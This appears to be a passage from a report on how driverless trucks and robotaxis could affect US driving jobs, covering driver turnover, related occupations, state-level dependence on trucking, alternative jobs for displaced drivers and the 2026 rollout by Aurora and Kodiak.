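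Freight rates are now rising quickly. Preliminary figures show that the Bureau's producer price index for trucking, which tracks what carriers charge, rose 10% between July and October 2026. Fong attributes the high rates mainly to a loss of carriers and drivers, since demand for freight has not grown much. Higher fuel prices may account for part of the increase, because carriers often pass fuel costs on to customers.

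Fong also reports recent wage increases for drivers, but average hourly earnings in for-hire trucking rose only 0.4% between July and September, according to official data, while the price index rose 6%. The earnings data cover production and nonsupervisory workers, a group that includes drivers. Pay may be slower to adjust than prices. Over a longer period, drivers' pay has grown faster than the median occupation's. Their median pay rose 29.6% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. Carriers' spending on driver benefits also rose 6.6% per mile in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, or ATRI (2026).

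### A shortage of drivers, or a problem keeping them?

The American Trucking Associations has argued since 2005 that carriers cannot find enough drivers, and people in the industry were already talking about a shortage in the late 1980s. Owner-operators' groups reply that plenty of people can drive a truck, but many leave because of the pay and conditions. The dispute matters for automation because, if carriers have trucks standing idle for lack of drivers, a driverless truck can fill a vacancy without putting anyone out of work.

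In a 2024 survey presented by Murray (2025) of ATRI, carriers ranked the driver shortage as their third most important issue and retention as their fifth, but neither was in the drivers' top ten. Drivers ranked truck parking first, pay second and delays at customers' premises fourth. Carriers' answers deserve some weight because they know how hard it is to fill their jobs, but a carrier may report a shortage when it can't find people at the pay it currently offers, and raising the pay might solve that.

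The growth in drivers' pay is better evidence for the carriers' view, because pay that rises faster than in most occupations suggests that employers had to compete for workers. The workforce is also older, so carriers will have to replace many drivers who retire over the next decade. But the number of employed drivers grew about twice as fast as total employment from 2015 to 2025, which would have been difficult if few people were willing to do the job. Demand for drivers could still have grown faster than their number did.

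Turnover is the strongest evidence of a retention problem. According to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025* (2025), in-house fleets lose 18.4% of their drivers in a year, while turnover at for-hire carriers is almost always over 30% and often over 50%. A carrier with 100 drivers and 50% turnover has to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Many of the drivers who quit go to another carrier, so a firm can be hiring constantly even when the country has enough drivers.

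A driver shortage could lead carriers to poach from one another, which may explain some of the turnover. But in-house fleets hire from the same pool of licensed drivers and keep far more of them. For-hire turnover also tends to stay high when freight is weak and drivers are plentiful.

FleetOwner attributes the in-house fleets' success partly to better pay. But in the Bureau's 2024 wage data, the median heavy truck driver earned more at a for-hire carrier ($59,570) than in wholesale ($57,260), manufacturing ($54,860) or construction ($54,170). These figures include many small fleets and different kinds of driving, so large in-house fleets could still pay more for comparable work. Working conditions probably matter too. A driver who delivers to the same shops from one warehouse can usually sleep at home, and may accept less money for that.

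The freight slump also weakens the case for a lasting driver shortage. By late 2025, respondents to ATRI's annual industry survey had become less concerned about a shortage, and Land Line was describing a glut of drivers. A shortage caused by an ageing workforce or a general dislike of the job would not have ended so quickly. It seems more likely that carriers run short of drivers when freight booms and have too many when it slows, and that high turnover keeps them constantly recruiting in between.

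The tight market of 2026 is closer to a real shortage, because the government has removed some drivers from the road and carriers cannot replace them immediately. Higher pay could bring back licensed drivers who left during the slump, and new drivers can train in a few months. If pay does not rise enough to attract them, carriers will have more reason to buy driverless trucks, and at first many of those trucks would haul loads that had no driver. In a slack market like 2024's, driverless trucks would compete with drivers who were already short of loads.

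## Which other jobs are tied to trucking or face the same technology?

Driverless trucks would affect other workers in different ways. A warehouse worker would unload the same goods whether or not the truck had a driver, and may have more to do if freight gets cheaper. A cook at a truck stop would lose customers even if more trucks went past. A taxi driver doesn't depend on trucking, but already competes with cars that use similar technology.

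The table gives federal figures for some of the larger occupations. The job counts include self-employed workers only for delivery, taxi and shuttle drivers. The pay figures exclude self-employed workers in every occupation.

| Job | Number, 2025 | Median annual pay | Likely effect of driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers, except emergency services | 202,810 | $50,340 | More loads to arrange, fewer drivers to manage |
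| Logisticians | 251,040 | About $82,300 | More freight to plan |
| Freight loaders at for-hire carriers | 98,480 | $45,770 | More freight to handle |
| Mechanics at for-hire carriers | 56,870 | $59,820 | More miles and more equipment to service |
| Delivery drivers and driver/sales workers | 1,531,300 (2024) | $43,950 | Less driving, but someone must still carry the goods |
| Taxi and ride-hail drivers | 204,200 | $42,100 | Direct competition from robotaxis |
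| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 251,500 | $37,290 | Some competition, though many passengers need help |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers at passenger transport firms | 56,310 | $49,390 (all bus drivers) | Possible competition later |

### Jobs that follow the freight

Driverless operation could cut the per-mile cost of running a truck by 15% to 25%, according to a study for the developer Aurora that Cannon (2026) describes in *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%*. If carriers passed that saving on, firms would probably ship more, and loaders, mechanics and warehouse workers would have more work.

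The increase may be modest, because even a 25% saving on trucking would lower a manufacturer's costs by only about 0.6 cents per dollar of output. That is unlikely to make people buy many more goods. Freight could also shift from rail to trucks, but some of the new work at truck terminals would then replace work in rail yards.

Warehousing belongs to a sector that also includes trucking, airlines, railways and couriers. The sector had about 6.6 million employees in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Transportation and Warehousing*. Driverless trucks could change how many people work in warehouses, and when and where they work. Trucks that run all night would mean more night shifts at the docks. With faster long trips, a retailer might serve a region from one large warehouse instead of two smaller ones.

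Mechanics' jobs look fairly safe. Tyres and brakes wear out with miles, whoever drives, and a driverless truck also has sensors and computers to maintain. Fewer crashes would reduce body repairs. The median mechanic at a for-hire carrier earns almost as much as the median driver there, $59,820 against $60,320, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The effect on office jobs is harder to predict. Dispatchers assign loads, but they also deal with drivers' working hours, breakdowns and requests to get home. A truck without a driver needs much less of these other tasks. Wagedex's *Dispatcher Salary* gives a national total of 202,810 dispatchers, including people who dispatch taxis and repair crews. A tenth of dispatchers earn $36,030 or less and a tenth earn $78,140 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-5032.00*.

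Freight agents and brokers find carriers for shippers' loads, negotiate prices and handle paperwork. AI software can do a growing part of that work whether or not the truck has a driver. Logisticians, who plan how goods move through a supply chain, do more varied work and earn much more. Their mean pay was $89,730, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). For all of these workers, software could reduce the labour needed per load faster than cheaper freight increases the number of loads.

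### Truck stops, motels and driving schools

Truck stops sell fuel, as well as meals, showers and snacks for drivers. Driverless trucks would still need fuel, though carriers might fuel them at their own yards. There would be no driver to buy the rest. Some truck stops could earn new income as transfer hubs, where staff would fuel and inspect trucks, but that would not help nearby restaurants.

Official statistics don't separate the cooks and cashiers who serve truckers from those who serve everyone else, so their number can only be roughly estimated. About one in five heavy truck drivers, or 450,000, works for a long-distance truckload carrier. If each spends $30 a day at the roadside on 240 days a year, they spend about $3.2 billion in total. At $100,000 of sales per worker, that supports some 32,000 jobs. The $30 and $100,000 figures are assumptions, and drivers on other routes also stop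 to eat, so the true number could easily be twice as high, though it is still likely to be in the tens of thousands.

Motels have less to lose than restaurants, because many long-haul drivers sleep in the cab.

Driving schools could lose income before any working driver does, because they depend on people who want to start a career in trucking. Someone who expects the job to disappear within ten years has little reason to spend three to six months training for it, even while carriers are still hiring.

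### Why ride-hail drivers are hard to count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* lists 204,200 taxi drivers in 2025, including people who drive for apps such as Uber and Lyft. Tax records suggest there are far more. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a summary of research by Katharine Abraham and colleagues, reports over 1.3 million taxi and limousine businesses with no employees in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2013. Most of the new businesses were individual app drivers.

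The tax-based count has kept growing since the pandemic. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 of these one-person businesses between 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025).

Most ride-hail drivers are independent contractors, so official counts of them differ for much the same reasons as counts of owner-operators. Part-time driving widens the gap. A nurse who drives two evenings a week may mention only the nursing job in a household survey. Tax records include that nurse, but they count someone who drove for three weeks the same as someone who drives all year. The 1.3 million figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people earn something from driving passengers, but not of how many depend on it.

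The median pay of $42,100 covers only employed taxi drivers, who make up about one in seven of the Bureau's total. Self-employed drivers usually pay for their own fuel and maintenance, so their fares aren't comparable with a wage.

The Bureau projects that the number of taxi and ride-hail drivers will grow by 12% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, because it expects more demand for ride-hailing. That growth will be hard to achieve if robotaxi companies carry out their plans.

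### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest US robotaxi service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The whole world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures (cited in Salvador 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*).

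The growth in the number of trips is less clear. Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March and was still saying "over half a million" in mid-November. Yet its weekly driverless miles rose by about 50% between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Driving without passengers may explain part of the difference. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California, where it completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, carried no passenger. Waymo may also not have updated its public figure.

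Robotaxis now have a substantial share of the market in a few cities. The research firm YipitData estimated that they took 15% of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (reported in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

The number of jobs involved is still small nationally. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, half a million weekly robotaxi trips equal the work of about 6,000 drivers. A fleet of 20,000 robotaxis, each making as many trips as today's, would do the work of about 31,000 drivers. Both estimates assume that every robotaxi trip replaces one with a human driver, which may not be true.

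### What has happened to human drivers' earnings?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income. Using a difference-in-differences method, they compared the change in income for drivers facing robotaxi competition with the change for a comparison group over the same period. Robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. In a survey, drivers also reported longer hours and more stress.

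That result may not carry over to US cities. It covers only the short run and traditional taxis, and a robotaxi's effect depends heavily on its price. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes a comparison in which Waymo was about 12.7% more expensive than Uber in San Francisco.

US evidence comes mostly from Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hail drivers' earnings. Drivers in cities with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% decline nationally, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Gross hourly pay rose by about 1.8% nationally but fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix.

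A later analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, gives a more favourable picture. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the share of the fare that Uber and Lyft kept fell by 17.6% in five cities with robotaxis and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. In San Francisco, riders paid the same median price as before, the platforms' median fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. But in Los Angeles the platforms' fee rate fell by only 3.3%, and drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

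Uber and Lyft may have absorbed much of the effect of competition in San Francisco by taking a smaller cut of fares, and done so to a much smaller extent in Los Angeles. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Average earnings could also be higher because casual drivers left and the rest worked longer.

Some robotaxi trips seem to add to Uber trips rather than replace them. In YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), riders who began using Waymo cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate as riders who never used Waymo. If Waymo were only replacing Uber, its customers should have cut back more. But the study had only 268 Waymo adopters, who were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing.

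Ride-hailing drivers may feel the change first through weaker recruitment. Antipov (2026) reports in *Таксуете на своей машине в надежде заработать?* that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for fewer trips and lower pay, though its only evidence so far is drivers' accounts and screenshots. Uber says it is already recruiting fewer drivers there. The union wants a limit on the number of robotaxis and a charge of 50 cents to $1 per ride to fund retraining. Waymo has proposed a $20 million fund to support workers.

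Uber's arrival in the 2010s is a useful precedent. NBER reports that existing taxi drivers with low earnings became more likely to leave the industry, and few of those who left took other jobs. In cities with unregulated taxi markets, higher-earning drivers were earning $1,200 a year less four years later. In tightly regulated New York, drivers' earnings seem to have risen slightly. Rules that limit competition can therefore protect existing drivers, though passengers may face higher fares or longer waits as a result.

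The same research found that people who had recently lost a job were 23% more likely to start driving passengers. Ride-hailing is an obvious fallback for truck drivers who lose work, but robotaxis could reduce the number of those jobs at the same time.

### Delivery, shuttle and bus drivers

These drivers also face automation, but many of them do more than drive. A driverless van can bring a parcel to the kerb, but someone or something still has to take it to the door. Shuttle drivers load luggage and operate wheelchair lifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 7% by 2035, partly because more older people will need transport to medical appointments.

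A city bus follows a fixed route, which should make the driving easier to automate, but its driver also handles fares and helps passengers who need it. Many bus drivers work for local governments and school districts. Private passenger transport firms, including taxi companies, had only 497,600 employees, including non-drivers, in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### New jobs around driverless vehicles

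Driverless trucks need people to inspect and fuel them, move trailers at hubs, repair sensors and help remotely when the software can't handle a situation. D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed research and interviewed experts for *Autonomous Trucking*, and they expect such work to last. They also expect driver assistance to spread faster than fully driverless trucks, which would keep more drivers in their cabs.

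Aurora's study, by the consultancy Steer Group, found that self-driving freight already supports 17,000 jobs, and that 82% of current workers in the field earn more than the national median. Those 17,000 jobs equal less than 1% of the number of heavy truck drivers. Studies of "supported" jobs usually include workers at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their wages, so fewer people probably work directly on self-driving trucks. Many of those who do are presumably engineers developing the system, and a company can run more trucks without hiring proportionally more engineers.

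The number of permanent jobs depends largely on how many trucks one remote worker can look after. If one worker can manage 20, a fleet of 100 trucks running day and night needs five people on duty at all times, or 21 full-time workers on 40-hour weeks. The same fleet would need at least 100 human drivers. If one worker could manage only five trucks, the fleet would need 84 remote workers and the saving in labour would mostly disappear. To succeed, a driverless trucking company therefore has to keep the number of remote workers low.

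Hub staff would add to the total, although drivers now do some of that work, such as inspections and coupling trailers. Some displaced drivers may get these jobs. Former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026).

### Are 8.4 million jobs at risk?

The American Trucking Associations' figure of 8.4 million "industry-related jobs" is plausible as a count of everyone whose work has something to do with trucks, but it does not measure how many jobs automation threatens. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Employment* counts 11.0 million people in transport-related occupations in 2024 and 7.4 million employees in the transportation and warehousing sector. About 4.1 million are in both groups, so the combined total is 14.3 million people, including pilots and train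 crews.

Such totals depend on which jobs statisticians count. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Employment in Transportation and Transportation-Related Occupations* notes that its broad definition may include some people who don't work in transport, and leaves out baggage porters because many of them work in hotels.

Heavy truck drivers, the only workers whom driverless trucks would replace directly, make up about 27% of the 8.4 million. The total also includes delivery and sales drivers, who use different vehicles that would probably be automated later. The rest, more than half of the total, don't drive for a living, and cheaper trucking could give many of them more work. All 8.4 million jobs would disappear only if most freight stopped moving. Truck-stop waitresses, whose jobs are at risk, may not be counted in the total.

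## Which places depend most on truck driving?

Arkansas depends on truck driving more than any other state. Heavy truck drivers held about 27 of every 1,000 jobs there in May 2023, twice the national rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. North Dakota, Nebraska, Iowa and Wyoming came next. Together with Arkansas, they had about 114,000 drivers, just over half as many as Texas, but the Texas economy is so large that driving makes up a much smaller share of its jobs.

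| Place | Heavy truck drivers, May 2023 | Per 1,000 jobs | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,044,400 | 13.5 | 1.00 |
| Arkansas | 34,460 | 27.1 | 2.01 |
| North Dakota | 11,170 | 26.8 | 1.99 |
| Nebraska | 24,720 | 24.7 | 1.83 |
| Iowa | 37,530 | 24.3 | 1.80 |
| Wyoming | 6,250 | 22.8 | 1.70 |
| Texas | 212,770 | 15.7 | 1.17 |
| California | 204,190 | 11.4 | 0.85 |
| New York State | 61,460 | 6.5 | 0.49 |
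| Laredo metropolitan area, Texas | 5,240 | 50.1 | 3.72 |
| Sioux City metropolitan area, Iowa and neighbouring states | 4,060 | 46.1 | 3.43 |
| Fayetteville metropolitan area, Arkansas and Missouri | 11,380 | 42.7 | 3.17 |
| Riverside metropolitan area, California | 43,170 | 26.0 | 1.93 |
| New York metropolitan area | 71,270 | 7.5 | 0.56 |
| Rural western North Dakota | 4,800 | 42.0 | 3.12 |
| Rural West Texas | 6,810 | 34.6 | 2.57 |
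| Rural north-eastern Wisconsin | 6,290 | 32.2 | 2.39 |

The ranking of states changes slowly. The five states with the highest concentrations of drivers were the same in May 2015, and so were the five with the most drivers (Texas, California, Pennsylvania, Florida and Ohio), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *10-4! Employment and wages of truck drivers* (2016). Texas still had 209,680 drivers in 2025, according to America by Numbers' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers Employment & Job Outlook in Wisconsin (2025)* (2026).

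The number of drivers in a place is a good guide to how many people may need help, but drivers' share of local jobs better indicates how much losing them would hurt the local economy. If a quarter of driving jobs disappeared everywhere, the New York metropolitan area would lose nearly 18,000 jobs, or 0.2% of its total. Laredo would lose only 1,300, but that is 1.25% of its jobs.

Output figures show a similar pattern. For-hire trucking produced 2.5% of Arkansas's GDP in 2024, according to state data on FRED. The share was 2.1% in Nebraska, 1.6% in Iowa, 1.0% in Texas and 0.7% in California, compared with 0.9% nationally. (All of these trucking figures predate the September 2026 revision.) California's for-hire trucking still added $29.0 billion, six times as much as Arkansas's and slightly more than Texas's $28.2 billion. Texas's share of the country's for-hire trucking output rose from 7%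 in 1997 to 11% in 2024, the largest gain.

### Working out a location quotient

The location quotient in the table is an occupation's share of local jobs divided by its share of national jobs. Arkansas had 34,460 heavy truck drivers among roughly 1,271,000 jobs, a share of 2.71%. The United States had 2,044,400 among roughly 151.9 million, a share of 1.35%. Dividing 2.71 by 1.35 gives Arkansas a location quotient of 2.01.

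At the national rate, Arkansas would have had about 17,100 drivers. The other 17,300 or so are the state's extra exposure.

In *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers*, Wang, Mack and colleagues applied the same formula to May 2020 data and found quotients of 2.34 for Arkansas, 2.21 for Nebraska and 2.12 for Wyoming. The concentration in these states seems to have eased since then, though it remains very high.

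### Inside the state averages

State averages can hide large local differences. California's quotient is only 0.85, and Wang and colleagues list the coastal states among those least likely to feel the effects of driverless trucks. Yet the Riverside area, a warehouse district inland from Los Angeles, has more heavy truck drivers than all of Arkansas and nearly the same concentration. Stockton, in California's Central Valley, has 35 heavy truck drivers per 1,000 jobs, while San Jose has fewer than five.

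Texas varies just as much. Dallas and Houston are a little above the national rate, with about 15 drivers per 1,000 jobs. The rate is 41 in Midland and 40 in Odessa, two oil cities in West Texas, and 50 in Laredo, on the Mexican border.

Rural areas vary widely in how much they depend on truck driving. The five with the highest concentration of drivers all have more than 31 per 1,000 jobs, while rural Alaska has only about eight.

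### The map of most common jobs

Many people know about trucking's geography from a 2015 map by NPR's *Planet Money* that showed the most common job in each state. Truck driver dominated the map. The category that includes truck drivers came first in nine states in 1978, 40 in 2000 and 29 in 2014, according to Overdrive's *Where driving jobs have arisen since 1978*.

The result depended heavily on how the Census Bureau groups jobs. According to NPR's notes, reproduced in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Map* (2015), the data put all truck drivers and delivery people into one very large category but counted primary and secondary school teachers separately. NPR also left out two big catch-all categories, for managers and salespeople who did not fit elsewhere, because the categories were too vague to mean much.

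Truck driving's rank among occupations in Arkansas depends on which jobs are grouped together. Heavy truck drivers were the fourth most common occupation there in 2025, with 32,220 jobs, according to America by Numbers. Fast-food and counter workers came first with 35,660, followed by retail salespeople and general managers. At the national rate of about nine delivery and sales drivers per 1,000 jobs, Arkansas would have around 11,000 of them. Adding them to the heavy truck drivers would put "truck driver" comfortably first.

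Counting self-employed drivers might make truck driving narrowly the most common occupation in Arkansas, even without delivery drivers. The state's own estimate for 2025 is 37,231 heavy truck drivers, according to Discover Arkansas' *2026 Act 613* (2026). That is probably higher than estimates that leave out the self-employed because it includes them. But Arkansas is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues cite Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), who placed trucking among the ten most common occupations in only 15 states.

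A job can also become a state's most common because another one shrinks. The biggest two-year change on the map came between 1988 and 1990, when truck drivers overtook secretaries in many south-western and south-central states. By then personal computers were taking over secretaries' work. According to NPR's notes, truck driving had escaped both foreign competition and automation, because a worker in China can't drive a truck in Ohio and "machines can't drive ...".

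Even a correct ranking would measure dependence poorly, because the most common occupation in Arkansas accounts for less than 3% of the state's jobs.

### Payroll, home and the road

NPR's map also counts drivers in the state where they live, as Gizmodo's *How The Most Common Job In Every State Has Changed* notes. The location quotients count them where they work, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects its occupational data from employers. The monthly job figures in the Arkansas Division of Workforce Services' *Arkansas Labor Market* (2026) also go by place of work. For a long-haul driver, that is presumably their employer's terminal or office, which they may seldom visit.

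Suppose a driver lives in Tulsa, Oklahoma, works for a carrier in north-west Arkansas and mostly hauls freight between Dallas and Atlanta. If a driverless truck takes over the route, three places lose something:

- **Arkansas loses the job on paper.** The real losses there would be among people who recruit, train and manage drivers. The carrier itself may do well, since it can now move freight more cheaply.
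- **Tulsa loses the wage.** The driver spends less in local shops, may fall behind on the mortgage and looks for other work nearby.
- **Towns along the highway lose a customer.** The driver no longer buys meals and showers at their truck stops.

The communities where drivers live usually have the most to lose. At the $30 a day assumed earlier, a driver spends about $7,200 a year on the road, or about an eighth of the median driver's pay. Much of the rest goes to those home communities.

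Payroll data are therefore the right source for studying effects on carriers and their office staff, and residence data for studying household incomes and the demand for retraining. Payroll data also miss owner-operators, whom residence data include. Neither source shows where drivers stop to eat. Truck traffic is a better guide, though it includes trucks that pass through without stopping.

Driverless trucks that begin on a few highways could affect states those highways don't cross. A new route in Texas could cost truck stops there some business, while most of the displaced drivers live in other states. A governor who looked only at local routes could miss layoffs among the state's residents.

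Local drivers usually live, start work and drive in the same area. Someone who delivers concrete, for example, starts at a yard near home, works around the same city and buys lunch there.

### Is it long-haul or local driving?

Two places with the same location quotient can face quite different risks because the official occupational category includes both long-haul and local drivers. Driverless trucks that run between highway hubs threaten long-haul jobs much more than local delivery jobs.

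Manufacturers of concrete, glass and similar products employed 77,500 heavy truck drivers in May 2023, waste collection firms 48,080 and fuel dealers 17,470, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of these drivers probably work close to home. Every region needs concrete and fuel, so these jobs alone would not push a place far above the national rate.

Oil probably explains why Midland, Odessa and western North Dakota are at the top of the table, because wells need truckloads of sand, water and pipe. Drivers there depend more on the oil price than on long-distance freight, though the quiet private roads around the wells could also suit driverless trucks. In Laredo, also at the top of the table, some drivers shuttle trailers across the border and others haul them hundreds of miles north. An automated system for highway driving could replace the long-distance drivers and leave the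 border drivers with more trailers to move.

The Fayetteville area, in north-west Arkansas, is home to Walmart and to J.B. Hunt, one of the country's largest carriers. Many of the drivers on payrolls there are likely to be long-haul drivers, and some probably live far away.

State output figures support this picture. For-hire trucking's share of GDP is about 2.8 times the national share in Arkansas and 2.3 times in Nebraska, while the concentration of drivers is 2 times the national level in Arkansas and 1.8 times in Nebraska. In-house fleets add drivers but mostly don't add to for-hire output, so the high concentration of drivers in these two states must come largely from for-hire carriers. In Iowa both figures are 1.8, which suggests a more ordinary mix of for-hire and in-house driving. This evidence is indirect, since for-hire carriers also do local work and a carrier's headquarters adds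 output without adding drivers.

### Where else could drivers work?

A place can absorb the loss of driving jobs more easily if other local employers pay about as much. Arkansas looks weak by this measure. Its heavy truck drivers earned over $57,000 on average in 2025. Three occupations employ more people in the state. Two of them, fast-food work and retail sales, paid $26,890 and $32,350. Few drivers could move quickly into the third, general management.

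Wang and colleagues tested this for 48 states in a study funded by the National Science Foundation. They used a federal database of what each occupation requires to draw up two lists of jobs that a displaced driver might take, with 25 occupations in all.

For the first list, they compared occupations on 220 characteristics, including skills, education and working values, and kept those in the same small cluster as truck driving. These included train drivers, ironworkers, crane operators and miners. For the second, they looked for jobs that share skills, tasks or an industry with trucking and need little preparation. This added jobs such as passenger vehicle driver, sailor and car body repairer. They then divided the number of jobs on each list by the number of heavy truck drivers in the state.

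The table gives their results as jobs per 100 drivers.

| State | Close-match list | Shared-skills list | Shared-skills list without passenger drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| Iowa | 7 | 27 | 11 |
| Arkansas | 11 | 32 | 12 |
| North Dakota | 10 | 59 | 37 |
| Wyoming | 23 | 74 | 47 |
| Texas | 11 | 45 | 25 |
| California | 14 | 59 | 23 |
| New York | 10 | 128 | 41 |
| Louisiana | 27 | 129 | 113 |

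If driverless trucks displaced 10% of drivers, 27 states would have enough alternative jobs for them on the close-match list. Only five states would have enough at 20%, and none would beyond 35%. On the shared-skills list, 30 states would have enough jobs even if half of all drivers were out of work.

Much of that hope depends on passenger-driving jobs. Wang and colleagues kept those jobs on the list because they expected driverless trucks to arrive before driverless passenger cars, but so far robotaxis have spread faster. If passenger-driving jobs are excluded, Louisiana is the only state that would have enough alternative jobs after a 50% displacement.

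The ratios also overstate drivers' prospects because nearly all of the jobs they count are already filled. A state with 100 crane operators may have only a few vacancies. But both lists leave out delivery driving, warehouse work and diesel repair, which many drivers could do. The ratios therefore don't show how many drivers would find work, but they are more useful for comparing states. They show that Nebraska, Iowa and Arkansas have many drivers and few similar jobs. Wyoming and North Dakota depend on trucking almost as much but have more alternatives.

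Pay is another difficulty, though not for every alternative job. The study's summary says that the alternatives paid less than truck driving, but its tables show that some paid much more. In Arkansas, train drivers earned $32,560 a year more than truck drivers, while passenger drivers earned less than half as much as truck drivers, a difference of $23,270. The better-paid jobs are scarce, and official projections at the time also had the number of train drivers falling by 4% between 2019 and 2029.

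Distance may be an even bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues treated each state as one labour market because they believed no finer occupational data existed, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the same data for metropolitan and rural areas. Many of the Texas jobs on the shared-skills list are probably at refineries and ports around Houston, about 300 miles from Laredo. Wang and colleagues also note that Americans over 35 have become less willing to move for work, and most truck drivers are older than that.

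## How fast could driverless trucks spread?

Very few driverless trucks are on the road now. The faster companies can add them, the more urgently drivers will need other work. Aurora, the leading developer on US highways, aims to have 200 by the end of 2026. About 450,000 people drive for long-distance truckload carriers. If the driverless fleet reaches 200 by then and doubles every year, it will equal a tenth of the long-haul fleet in late 2034.

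### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, the first such service with heavy trucks on US public roads (Aurora 2025). By July 2026 it had 10 routes across the southern states, according to a company press release (Aurora 2026). Its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Four ordinary long-haul trucks together travel about that far in a year.

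Somebody was probably in the cab for most of those miles. Soon after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to carry an observer because the trucks contained prototype parts, Trucking Dive reports. Aurora said the observer wasn't necessary but agreed, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. Aurora still counts these trips as driverless because the system did the driving. In July 2026, it launched its second-generation trucks, which use a model from another manufacturer, International, and are supposed to run without an observer.

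Aurora's revenue also suggests that it still relies heavily on people. It earned $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At about $2 a mile, the price Aurora is aiming for, earning that much would take about a million miles. That is more than twice the distance its trucks have driven without a driver since the launch, so trucks with safety drivers presumably earned most of the money.

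Kodiak has the clearer record of running trucks with nobody on board. At the end of June 2026, it had 35 such trucks operating in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, according to Kodiak AI (2026). They haul sand for oil wells, away from the interstate highways.

Kodiak has chosen Dallas to Houston as its first highway route and already completes test runs there without anyone intervening, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). The service had not launched by 1 December, when Fisher (2026) described its debut as near in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*. Kodiak rated its safety case 84% complete in February and 93% complete at the end of August. At that average pace it would reach 100% in January 2027, slightly after the company's deadline, though the last few points may be harder than the first.

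| Developer | Running so far | Company targets and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 10 highway routes and nearly 440,000 miles by mid-2026, probably most of them with an observer | 200 trucks by the end of 2026; 500 for the carrier Hirschbach in 2027–28 |
| Kodiak | 35 trucks with empty cabs in the oilfields; highway tests | Highway launch by the end of 2026; 75 trucks for the carrier DTL Transport |

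It is harder to judge how far along other developers are. Waabi is confident that its system is ready for commercial use, Fong writes, but that confidence is not evidence of commercial use. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), though trucks in a commercial service can still carry observers. Gatik concentrates on short, fixed routes between warehouses and shops, so its progress matters more to local drivers than to long-haul ones.

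The orders are also less substantial than they sound. Hirschbach's order for 500 trucks rests on a memorandum of understanding, which usually lets either side back out. DTL's agreement with Kodiak, reported in *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026), covers far fewer trucks than one large carrier operates.

Aurora has come fairly close to its recent targets. It planned to reach El Paso by the end of 2025 and was running there by October, though only one way. It promised the second-generation trucks for the second quarter of 2026 and delivered them three weeks late. The industry's longer record is much worse. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which closed, and TuSimple, which left the United States. Waymo and Uber gave up on trucks. Aurora's current target is far more ambitious than its earlier ones,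 because it had only five driverless trucks in regular service in October 2025.

### What a driverless mile costs

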